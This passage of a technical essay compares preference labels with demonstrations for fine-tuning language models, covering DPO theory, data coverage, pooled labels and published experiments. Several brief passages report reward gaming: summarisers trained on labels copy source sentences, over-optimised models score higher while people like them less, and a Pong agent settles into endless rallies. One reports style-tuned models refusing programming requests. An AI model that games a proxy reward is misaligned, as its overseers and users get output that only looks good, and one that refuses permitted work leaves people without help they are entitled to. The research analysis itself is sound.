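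The ROUGE-L test also points to a type of task where the argument fails because judging an answer requires the same skill that is missing. Suppose a user asks how to preserve green beans in jars. One answer recommends a long boil in an ordinary pot, and the other recommends a pressure canner. Both answers read well, and tasting the beans wouldn't show which method is safe. To choose correctly, the reader must know that boiling water isn't hot enough to kill botulism spores in a low-acid vegetable, and anyone who knows that could have written the part of the answer that matters.

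In other tasks, judging feels easy but people get it wrong. If labellers reward a confident tone, a reward model can learn "sounds confident" from very few labels, because it is a simple rule. The reward model's preference for simple rules, which reduces the number of labels it needs, is then a disadvantage, because the language model will be trained to satisfy the wrong rule.

### Why the starting model matters

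Even a perfect judge can only work with what the language model might write. Penalised training has as its optimum the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to add up to 1, as in the derivation of DPO. Take a response with starting probability $q$ whose reward exceeds that of every alternative by $a$, and let the alternatives be equally good. Its probability after ideal training is

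$$\frac{q\,e^{a/\beta}}{q\,e^{a/\beta} + (1-q)}.$$

If $q$ is 0.001 and $a$ is $5\beta$, the multiplier is about 148 and the response's probability rises to $0.148/(0.148+0.999)$, or about 0.13. The same multiplier has very different effects at other values of $q$.

| Starting probability | After an advantage of $5\beta$ | After an advantage of $10\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.9996 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
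| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $\beta$ is 0.1, an advantage of $5\beta$ is a reward gap of 0.5, which corresponds to people choosing the better response 62% of the time. Preference training can therefore turn a mild preference into a large change in behaviour, but only if the model already shows the behaviour to some degree, because a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

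Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but in practice a probability of one in a billion has the same effect. The formula describes a perfect optimiser that considers every possible response, whereas reinforcement learning learns only from responses the model samples, and the model will almost certainly never sample that one.

Zhao and colleagues also distinguish between bringing useful behaviour within a model's reach and reshaping behaviour already within reach. In their account, training on a fixed set of preference pairs usually reshapes behaviour, while demonstrations can do either. They also separate the chance that a model begins an answer usefully from the chance that it continues well after that beginning. For example, a model might give correct canning times whenever its answer opens with "use a pressure canner", but seldom open that way. Preference labels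 could then help a great deal by making that opening more likely. If the model doesn't know the correct times, though, a better opening won't supply them.

A weak starting model also makes labels less informative. Suppose each response is either good or bad, and the model writes a good one with probability $p$. Two independent samples differ in quality with probability $2p(1-p)$, since either one can be the good one. This is about 0.02 at $p=0.01$ and 0.42 at $p=0.3$. A developer who collects 5,000 labels would therefore get about 100 pairs with one good and one bad response from the weaker model, and 2,100 from the stronger. At Lambert's lower figure of a dollar per label, each such pair costs about 50 dollars with the weaker model and under 2.50 with the stronger.

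Sampling more responses per prompt raises the chance of getting at least one good response. With 25 samples and $p=0.01$, that chance is 22%, though a person or a program must then identify the good response. Real responses also vary by degree, so a model may still learn something from a comparison between two bad ones. A developer can also create contrasts by taking the two responses from different sources, including two weak models of unequal ability, a case that has its own theorem. Using other sources solves the labelling problem, but the language model must still be able to learn to write the better response.

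### What the data has to cover

When pairs are borrowed, their labels may not cover enough of the space of possible responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives different coverage requirements for offline methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of pairs, and online methods, which sample from the model during training.

They assume that the reference model wrote the labelled responses, and they measure coverage by the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. If a trained model gives a response a probability of 0.13 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 130. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant $C$ for every response and every model that training could produce. Over all possible texts, this is a very strong requirement. If $C$ is 1,000, any response that some candidate model could give with probability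 1 must have a reference probability of at least 0.001, and each prompt can have at most 1,000 such responses.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail badly without global coverage. Their example has three possible responses, and the reference model writes only two of them. Suppose those two are equally good and each starts with a probability of 0.5. The ideal model keeps these probabilities. But a model that gives the two 0.45 each, and the remaining 0.10 to the third response, which nobody has judged, has the same DPO loss. This is because the loss contains only the difference between the two log-ratios, and both have fallen equally. The loss would also be the same if the two had 0.05 each and the model wrote the third response 90% of the time.

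The failure remains even if DPO's implicit rewards are nearly right in absolute terms for the responses in the data. Song and colleagues make this assumption, which is stronger than DPO normally justifies because labels determine only differences in reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model that gives the third response a probability of 0.10 has an error of only about 0.01 in each of the two rewards.

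An online method would penalize this. When the model samples the third response, the KL penalty compares the response's new probability with its probability under the reference model, and the penalty is infinite if the response is impossible under the reference model. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. The data then only has to cover models within that distance, a condition they call local coverage. For both kinds of method, the shortfall from the best achievable result grows in proportion to the coverage constant times the square root of the reward error, and the local constant is never larger than the global one.

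The local guarantee may still be weak. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit on the divergence is 20, which still allows a model to make particular responses enormously more likely. An online method also relies on its reward model to score responses that no one has labelled, so the proof needs bounded scores.

Based on the theory, Song and colleagues keep the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and add a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the model. In summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, this hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. On a Llama 3 chat model, ordinary DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO held it at 8.09. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning on the summaries. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage is not the whole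 explanation, and suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better. Swamy and colleagues later made a similar argument.

The three-response example treats responses as unrelated, so a label on one gives no information about another. Language models represent similar responses in similar ways, which can make up for missing coverage. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers that determined its quality, and generated labels for only 50 of them, leaving out the best one. Both DPO and an online method raised the best response's probability, even as the average probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. Such a fall, which Lambert counts among DPO's weaknesses, can thus be a sign of successful generalisation. In a repeat of the simulation with 500 unrelated responses, DPO also moved probability to the unlabelled half, but it did so regardless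 of their quality.

Both guarantees also assume that the model will be used on prompts from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The borrowed engineering archive contains no cooking questions, so neither guarantee applies to the cooking assistant, however varied the engineers' answers are. Any benefit from the archive depends on the model representing good engineering answers and good cooking answers in similar ways, and the coverage theorems do not establish whether it does.

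### What the labels leave undetermined

Even when the data covers every response, preference labels cannot determine whether a constant $c(x)$ has been added to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant doesn't change the outcome of penalised training either. It multiplies each term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ by the same factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the terms are rescaled to sum to one.

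The missing constant is therefore harmless if the developer only wants the model to favour better answers to each question, but it matters when a decision depends on the absolute score. For example, a cooking assistant might hand a question to a human expert whenever its best answer scores below 2, but comparison labels don't determine which answers fall below 2. A developer who wants to keep the model's best answers as demonstrations has the same problem when deciding which ones are good enough. Both uses require some absolute judgements, such as ratings or pass marks, in addition to comparisons.

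The size of a reward gap reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. A small improvement that nearly everyone notices therefore gets a larger gap than a large one that many overlook. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $s$ of labellers prefer response A to response B, the fitted gap is $\log(s/(1-s))$. When 99% prefer an answer with its spelling mistakes corrected, the gap is 4.6. When 60% prefer an answer that warns about a rare but dangerous allergy, the gap is 0.41.

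### Pooled labels and hidden context

Labellers may also disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is not in the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the criterion they applied. Training must then combine conflicting labels into one score.

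Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method of training a reward model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often each one beats the others on average. For example, three answers to someone who wants a better tomato sauce might suggest red wine (A), a longer simmer (B) and more salt (C). Suppose 60% of labellers rank them A, B, C, and the other 40%, who avoid alcohol, rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first although most people prefer A to B. Without the salt answer, A would have come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses were in the dataset, and someone who borrows the dataset did not choose those.

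Majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards for the three answers can represent this cycle, and the fitted model gives all three the same score. Swamy and colleagues suggest training models that judge pairs directly instead of scoring each answer.

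Pooling labels also loses the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. If 20% of users gain 10 units of benefit from the information and 80% lose 1 unit through the distraction, mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 1.2 units, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out. If the 20% gained only 3 units, the average would be a loss of 0.2 units, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons do give the correct ranking when disagreement is just random noise that affects all responses alike.

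Researchers tested the effect on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, where some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful output. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of pairs, but it recognised helpfulness no better than chance. One trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained on both sets of labels did so in 25.1%.

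Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. In the better of two versions, judging responses by the bottom of that range reduced the harmful preferences to 13.4%. Helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary pooling. The method doesn't require information about which criterion each labeller used, but it can only detect disagreement among the people who supplied the labels. When a dataset is borrowed, those people may not include the intended users.

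Suppose 70% of the engineers who labelled the archive prefer a long answer to a short one, but only 20% of the cooks who will use the assistant do. The engineers' labels give a fitted reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or +0.85 in favour of the long answer. The cooks' labels would have given $\log(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39. The fitted gap therefore has the wrong sign for the cooks, and this error can't be detected from the engineers' labels alone. Collecting more labels from engineers would only make the estimate of +0.85 more precise.

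Training can exaggerate the error. If the starting model writes the long and the short answer equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal model writes the long one 70% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 multiplies the effect of the reward gap by ten, so the model gives the cooks the long answer, which a majority of the engineers preferred, more than 99.9% of the time.

Adding cooks' labels to the pool corrects the estimate inefficiently. With 10,000 labels from engineers, bringing the gap to zero would take about 6,700 from cooks, and the pooled estimate would never reach −1.39. But a separate sample of 200 cooks' labels would put the share preferring long answers at 20%, give or take about 6 percentage points, which is enough to show that the preference is reversed among cooks. The developer could then fit the two groups separately, or give the reward model each label's group as an input,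 so that this part of the context is no longer hidden.

### Preferences as evidence about a target distribution

The jump from 70% to near-certainty follows from treating preferences as rewards to be maximised. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from a different assumption, that there is an ideal language model $\pi^*$ and that preferences reveal how likely it is to write each response:

$$\frac{P(A \succ B \mid x)}{P(B \succ A \mid x)} = \left(\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

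The left side is the odds that people prefer A to B. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly people's choices reflect differences in probability. If $\gamma=1$ and these are the only two possible answers, a 70% preference for the long answer means the ideal model writes it 70% of the time. The aim of training is then to estimate the distribution $\pi^*$, and more data should bring the estimate closer to it.

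Ordinary penalised training doesn't have this property. If $\beta$ stays fixed, the penalty keeps pulling the model towards the reference model no matter how many labels are collected. If $\beta$ shrinks to zero as the data grows, the model ends up always giving its highest-scoring response. *Beyond RLHF* derives three training objectives that avoid both problems. One resembles DPO but omits the reference model's terms from the loss, and in practice adds a separate KL penalty. Another trains the language model to reproduce the preference probabilities predicted by a reward model. The third is close to standard reinforcement learning from a reward model, with a bonus for varied output.

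All three come with a guarantee that the KL divergence between the ideal and the trained model shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels. For the objectives closest to DPO and to reinforcement learning, the bounds are roughly

$$\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}+\frac{C_R}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln|R|}{n}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate language models and $|R|$ the number of candidate reward models, while $C_\Pi$ and $C_R$ measure how poorly the labelled responses cover what each set needs. If judging is simpler than producing, $|R|$ is much smaller than $|\Pi|$. With $\gamma=1$, both coverage terms at 50, $\ln|\Pi|$ at 1,000 and $\ln|R|$ at 100, the bounds are $50{,}000/n$ and $6{,}000/n$. Poor coverage multiplies $\ln|\Pi|$, the term for learning to write, in the first bound, but only $\ln|R|$, the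 term for learning to judge, in the second. The comparison combines the arguments about coverage and judging, although upper bounds cannot prove that one method will do better.

In summarisation with Pythia-6.9B, the new objective closest to DPO beat human-written summaries 59.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for DPO. The new objective closest to reinforcement learning beat them 84.0% of the time, compared with 82.0% for standard reinforcement learning. These gains were far smaller than the difference between training on fixed pairs and training on the model's own samples, which was at least 25 percentage points.

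This assumption is questionable because it equates how much people like a response with how often an ideal model would write those exact words. A full recipe may have billions of excellent wordings, so each must have a tiny probability, while "I don't know" can easily have a probability of 0.01. Taken literally, the formula implies that people would prefer "I don't know" to almost any particular recipe. A small $\gamma$ makes the predicted preference weaker, but the labels cannot determine $\gamma$, so developers have to choose it. With $\gamma=0.5$, the same 70% preference implies an ideal model that writes the long answer 84% of the time.

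With borrowed labels, the model also has to converge to the right target. The engineers' labels are evidence about the model that engineers would want. With $\gamma=1$, adding more of these labels brings the cooking assistant closer to writing the long answer 70% of the time, whereas the cooks' own labels would have led it to write the long answer 20% of the time.

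## Experiments comparing preference labels with demonstrations

In one of the best-known experiments with preference labels alone, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, as reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The robot started with random movements, although in theory preference labels can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows occasionally. The training used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. For each one, a researcher watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better. A reward model learned from these choices, reinforcement learning adjusted the robot's movements to raise the predicted reward, and the improved robot supplied the next clips. By the end, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

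The backflip result fits the theory because labellers didn't need to see a complete backflip before they could give useful preferences. They can prefer a clip in which the robot leans back to one in which it falls on its face, and once it leans back often, they can prefer a clip with a small hop. Christiano and colleagues describe the same effect in a driving game. Random play rarely overtakes another car, but their labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting player beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score.

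Rewarding progress in stages requires new labels as the behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. A borrowed preference dataset has the same limitation, since its labels cover only what the earlier model could do. Too few labels can also stall progress. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) reports a run of the same method with 350 annotations in which the learner did only one backflip, though the goal was to do as many as possible in eight seconds.

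A person can recognise a backflip but would struggle to demonstrate one well by steering every joint of a robot shaped nothing like a human body. The experiment therefore had no group trained on demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues instead compared training on labels with training on known reward functions, and found that 700 labels did nearly as well on eight standard robot tasks.

### Summaries copied from the source

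Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, and one of their tasks allowed a direct comparison with demonstrations. The fiction task did not, because nobody had written demonstrations for it, although many writers could have done so for pay. In that task, labellers preferred the trained model's vivid continuations to the starting model's 86% of the time. Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 did not improve the results, nor did collecting them throughout training.

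Demonstrations existed for summarization, since Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary and the news articles came with reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues trained one version of GPT-2 on these demonstrations, another on 60,000 human choices, and a third on the demonstrations and then the choices. They then checked 30 summaries from each version for accuracy and measured how often a summary began with the first three words of its source.

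| Training | Opens with the source's first three words (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| None for the task | 1.3% / 10.4% | 6 / 6 |
| Demonstrations only | 1.5% / 9.4% | 8 / 19 |
| Preference labels only | 28.3% / 77.6% | 26 / 29 |
| Demonstrations, then labels | 7.9% / 16.6% | 11 / 20 |

The labellers preferred the labels-only model to the demonstrations-only model for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. They also preferred it to the model trained on both, for 80% of the posts and 74% of the articles, so at face value, adding demonstrations made the model worse.

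However, the labels-only model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the model trained on both labels and demonstrations. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate and quick to check. The model was somewhat selective in what it copied, and hardly ever reproduced the opening of a post that began with "hi" or "hello". But the same labellers preferred the source's first three sentences, which can be copied without any training, to the model's summary for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

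People who summarise a text usually rephrase it, so the human-written summaries included paraphrasing, which the labels left out. A developer who relies on labels alone has to think of every such quality and ask for it, while demonstrations supply some of them even if nobody has noticed that they matter. Demonstrations can also teach habits the model can't yet carry out reliably. The models trained on them paraphrased, but often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly.

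### Better labels on top of poor demonstrations

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the Reddit posts again, with larger models and more careful labelling. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches so that they could check quality between rounds. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons, and every model they trained on it started from SFT on Reddit users' own summaries.

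Demonstrations existed for this task but were poor, and models trained with preference labels wrote much better summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on labels to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only on the Reddit users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Labellers gave the top score of 7 to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on labels, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. Length accounted for roughly a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead over the supervised model of the same size, but with length held equal, people still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

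The two kinds of data had such different origins that the experiment can't show whether comparisons are more effective training data than demonstrations, although the result is often taken to mean that they are. The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written quickly at the end of their posts. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work and a good deal of the researchers' own time. A fair test would have paid the same labellers to spend the same hours writing summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford this.

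They also tested the models on news articles, which the models had not been trained to summarise. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit demonstrations and preference labels scored almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on the news summaries, though its summaries were only about half as long. A model trained only on the Reddit demonstrations did clearly worse. This is encouraging for a developer with no demonstrations of the target task, because demonstrations and labels for one kind of summary largely replaced demonstrations for another. But the two tasks are similar, and the news summaries set a low standard, since labellers again preferred the first three sentences of the article to them.

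Even with good labels, optimizing a model too far against a reward model can make its summaries worse. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty on a model trained with an earlier reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the predicted preference kept rising. With the weakest penalty, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

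OpenAI next applied the method to the full range of requests that users send to a language model. For InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists 12,725 training demonstrations, 33,207 prompts for the reward model and 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning. A labeller ranked four to nine responses to each reward-model prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total. The pairs overlap a good deal, because ranking A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.

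The two datasets also had different sources. Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts that came with demonstrations, many of them at the start of the project, whereas customers sent 80% of the prompts used for rankings. OpenAI used demonstrations for the initial training, and rankings then covered the requests customers made. OpenAI could have paid for more demonstrations of those requests too, so the obstacle in InstructGPT's case was cost. The dataset sizes show how OpenAI divided the work, but not whether the division was a good one.

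### Dividing a fixed budget

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) used more than 1,000 training runs to test how to divide a data budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. It assumes that a developer has prompts but no responses or labels, and can buy a fixed number of training examples, from 100 to 20,000. The developer spends 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the budget on demonstrations, and the rest on preference pairs. When a run used both, SFT on the demonstrations came before DPO on the pairs.

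Most runs used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and others used smaller members of both families, down to 1 billion. All were pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. There were four tasks:

- summarising Reddit posts, with the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues as the preference data;
- giving helpful answers, with data from HelpSteer;
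- following precise instructions, such as limits on format;
- solving school mathematics problems in numbered steps.

For the first two tasks, GPT-4o judged the model's responses against reference responses. For the other tasks, standard tests checked whether the model followed each instruction or reached the right answer.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the number of examples grew beyond that, the best mixture contained a larger share of preference pairs. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. A developer who could buy either kind of data would therefore have wasted much of the money spent on demonstrations after the first thousand or so. In mathematics, however, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

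The trend towards more labels did not hold when the share of demonstrations reached zero. DPO applied directly to the smaller pretrained models brought little or no improvement on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model improved at summarising and following instructions once there was enough data, but gained little in mathematics. Results with KTO were similar. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced 1,000 of 10,000 preference pairs with demonstrations, mathematics scores rose sharply. They put the improvement from such a small share at 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as the share of demonstrations grew from zero to 1% and then to 10%.

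The models' answers to one test problem show what went wrong. A pair of boots costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels combined, and the heels cost 33 and 66 dollars, so the boots cost 104. The untrained model just answered 200. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it began to write out steps but got stuck repeating a line in which the total came to "38 + 0". After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, it worked through the problem in the right format but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 preference pairs got the right answer.

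Response lengths on 50 test questions show the same problem. The solutions in the training data averaged 457 characters, and the model trained on both kinds of data averaged 446. The model trained with DPO alone averaged 568, and much of its output was rambling. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw similar behavior when they ran DPO on pretrained Llama models. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between the pretrained model's usual answers and the format they wanted. The model usually answered a mathematics question in a word or two, and DPO's penalty discourages large departures from the reference model. Weakening that penalty helped slightly.

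According to the theory, the model initially gave step-by-step solutions a very low probability, and 1,000 demonstrations raised it enough for the preference labels to be useful.

### How far the cold start applies

Raghavendra and colleagues call this failure the cold-start problem. It is the best evidence here that preference labels can't fully replace demonstrations, but several features of the experiment make the result hard to apply to a developer who has no demonstrations.

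Raghavendra and colleagues sampled the responses for the mathematics pairs from a Llama model that they had already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, because the pretrained model's own attempts were too poor. GPT-4o, given the correct answer, then scored each response from 1 to 5. A developer without demonstrations could not have made these pairs, so the labels-only runs failed despite an unfair advantage. However, the pretrained model was also handicapped by learning from off-policy responses that it would hardly ever have written. The runs don't show what would have happened if people had compared the model's own answers in several rounds, as the researchers did with the robot. Raghavendra and colleagues mention that DeepSeek had improved a pretrained model's reasoning by reinforcement learning without any SFT, though they also cite DeepSeek's papers as reporting a similar cold-start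 problem.

The starting model matters at least as much. In 2026, fine-tuning can start from a model that already follows instructions and shows its working. The first 1,000 mathematics demonstrations mostly taught how to lay out an answer, which such a model can largely do already. Labels alone may therefore be enough when the required format is ordinary prose, but even an instruction-tuned model may need some demonstrations for an unusual format, such as a laboratory's own template for reporting a failed experiment. The experiment included no instruction-tuned models, so this is an inference from how the pretrained models failed.

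A more recent experiment appears to show that preference training needs no demonstrations. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. With about 283,000 examples, SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. They ran each version once, so differences this small mean little, but DPO clearly worked without SFT.

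It worked because the preference pairs were the demonstrations in another form. The chosen response was the correct answer, "yes" or "no", and the rejected response was the other one. Feng and Yang give a version of the DPO loss without the reference model. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct answer and $1-p$ to the wrong one, that loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

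With $\beta = 1$, the expression inside the logarithm is $p$, so the loss is $-\log p$, the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used $\beta = 0.2$, which changes how strongly each example affects training but not how much information it contains. When there are only two possible answers, knowing which is better is the same as knowing which is right. A preference between two summaries gives the model far less information, since there may be a better summary that nobody has written.

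Their other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines, with Shakespeare's own lines as the chosen responses. Applied to a model already fine-tuned on the sonnets, DPO raised its score for overlap with the original text by 0.19 with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from poems the model had not seen. Changing the random seed moved the score by about as much. Taking several rejected continuations for each poem increased the number of pairs to 325 but brought no gain, probably because there were still only 65 different poems. Neither task was short of demonstrations, so the study provides little evidence about training without them. It suggests that a developer who has good demonstrations gains little by turning them into preference pairs, at least with a model this small.

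### A few demonstrations against hundreds of labels

Turning demonstrations into preference pairs worked much better in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), where the goal was a model that writes emails or articles in one person's style. That person can write in the style but won't write a thousand examples, so demonstrations are scarce because of the effort they take.

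Their method, called DITTO, needs fewer than ten demonstrations. It begins with brief SFT on them. The model then writes its own responses to the same prompts, and training treats the person's text as the chosen response and the model's as the rejected one. After some DPO on these pairs, the improved model writes new responses, which become the next rejected ones. DITTO also assumes that each version of the model is better than the versions before it. If $D_E$ stands for the demonstrations and $D_t$ for the responses written after round $t$, the full order of preference is

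$$D_E \succ D_t \succ D_{t-1} \succ \dots \succ D_0.$$

In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with one of the latest responses, 20% compare a demonstration with an older response, and 10% compare a later response with an earlier one. All the labels are pseudo-labels, which a rule assigns without human annotation.

Shaikh and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on seven texts from each of 20 authors. GPT-4 judged which method's output sounded more like the author. Averaged across authors, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods, and SFT on the same texts won 65%. Few-shot prompting GPT-4 with the texts won 59%, and SPIN, an earlier self-play method designed for thousands of demonstrations, won 57%. Across the benchmarks and a user study, they report that DITTO led few-shot prompting, SFT and self-play by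 an average of 19 percentage points.

The user study had 16 participants, who each supplied four emails and then compared outputs without knowing which method had written them. DITTO won 69% of its comparisons, SFT won 56%, and the participants' own prompts won 47%. The prompts did poorly even though many participants were doctoral students used to prompting language models, which suggests that people can show what they want in an email more easily than they can describe it.

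DITTO worked better when it drew new samples in each round. When Shaikh and colleagues instead generated all the rejected responses at the start, its win rate on one set of authors fell from 70% to 57%. As with the robot in Pong, pairs made at the start could not correct faults that appeared later.

DITTO's comparison with human labels is the most direct challenge to the idea that labels can replace demonstrations. One researcher wrote four demonstrations and also labelled 500 pairs of emails sampled from the Mistral model. DPO on all 500 pairs did not bring the model any closer to DITTO's result with four demonstrations. The labels helped when the pairs came from a model first fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but more than 500 pairs would still have been needed to match DITTO.

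One likely reason is the starting model. If it never writes as tersely as the user, every preference label compares two wordy emails. Demonstrations can also carry more information. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so 500 choices carry at most 500 bits. If the model would give each token of the user's emails a probability of one in four, each token carries two bits, and four 150-token emails carry 1,200 bits. Much of this information concerns the subject of the emails rather than their style, but the same is true of the labels.

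The comparison involved only one person, and each win rate rests on only 20 pairs of outputs. Shaikh and colleagues call it preliminary. The task also favours demonstrations more than most tasks do, because a person's own writing is by definition the best example of their style. DITTO ranks every demonstration above everything the model writes, so many of its labels will be wrong when the demonstrations are poor. On the Reddit summaries, for instance, labellers preferred a good model's output to the demonstration most of the time, so DITTO's rule would often have labelled the pair backwards. Shaikh and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can surpass the demonstrator under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that the demonstrator's responses are the best on average.

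DITTO's gains also came with some loss of other abilities. When asked to write programs, models trained to write like one person sometimes produced refusals that included statements about not knowing how. The method also depended on a starting model that could already follow instructions. When Shaikh and colleagues prompted a pretrained Mistral model with the same texts or fine-tuned it on them, it won only about one comparison in ten against DITTO.

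The participants could write a demonstration by editing a draft from GPT-4, and they often changed nearly half of it. This may be the most useful detail for a developer who believes that no demonstrations exist, because editing a draft takes less effort than writing from nothing and still produces a demonstration. The approach fails only where nobody can improve on the draft.

### The price of a label and of a demonstration

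Preference labels were a better purchase than demonstrations for school mathematics and general helpfulness beyond about 1,000 examples, but four demonstrations worked better than 500 labels for matching one person's email style. The choice therefore depends on both the task and the prices, and little price data has been published.

Christiano and colleagues' labellers compared clips a second or two long and needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, 5,000 labels take about five hours, which came to 36 dollars at the American minimum wage, or less than a cent each. Lambert puts the price for language models in 2026 at a dollar or more per label, over a hundred times higher, because the labeller has to read two long responses and may need to know the subject.

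Raghavendra and colleagues report that when GPT-4o produced the mathematics data in early 2025, a demonstration cost 0.23 cents and a preference label 0.11 cents, or about half as much. For human work, they take their estimates from two other papers: 0.50 to 1.00 dollars for a written example (Kiela and colleagues, 2021) and 0.67 dollars for a preference label (Lee and colleagues, 2024). Raghavendra and colleagues describe this as a ratio between two to one and one to one, but the ratio is actually between 1.5 and 0.75, so at the lower end a demonstration would be cheaper than a label. The estimate for written examples also comes from a paper on building benchmarks, and a carefully tested recipe or a working web application would cost more than a dollar.

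Because the true cost ratio is so uncertain, Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated their mathematics and instruction-following results for several other ratios, from a demonstration costing ten times as much as a label to one costing a fifth as much. In most cases, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and spend the rest of the budget on labels. Buying mainly demonstrations made sense only when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than labels.

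The advice to spend 10% on demonstrations means 10% of the examples, which can be a very different share of the money. Suppose the cooking assistant's developer wants 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 labels. At a dollar per demonstration and 0.67 dollars per label, the demonstrations cost 1,000 dollars out of about 7,000. If a cook has to test each recipe and charges 50 dollars, while a label costs one dollar, the demonstrations cost 50,000 dollars out of 59,000. With 100 demonstrations and 9,900 labels, the total falls to 14,900 dollars. An instruction-tuned model can already write in the format of a recipe, so 100 demonstrations may well be enough to show it what this developer wants.

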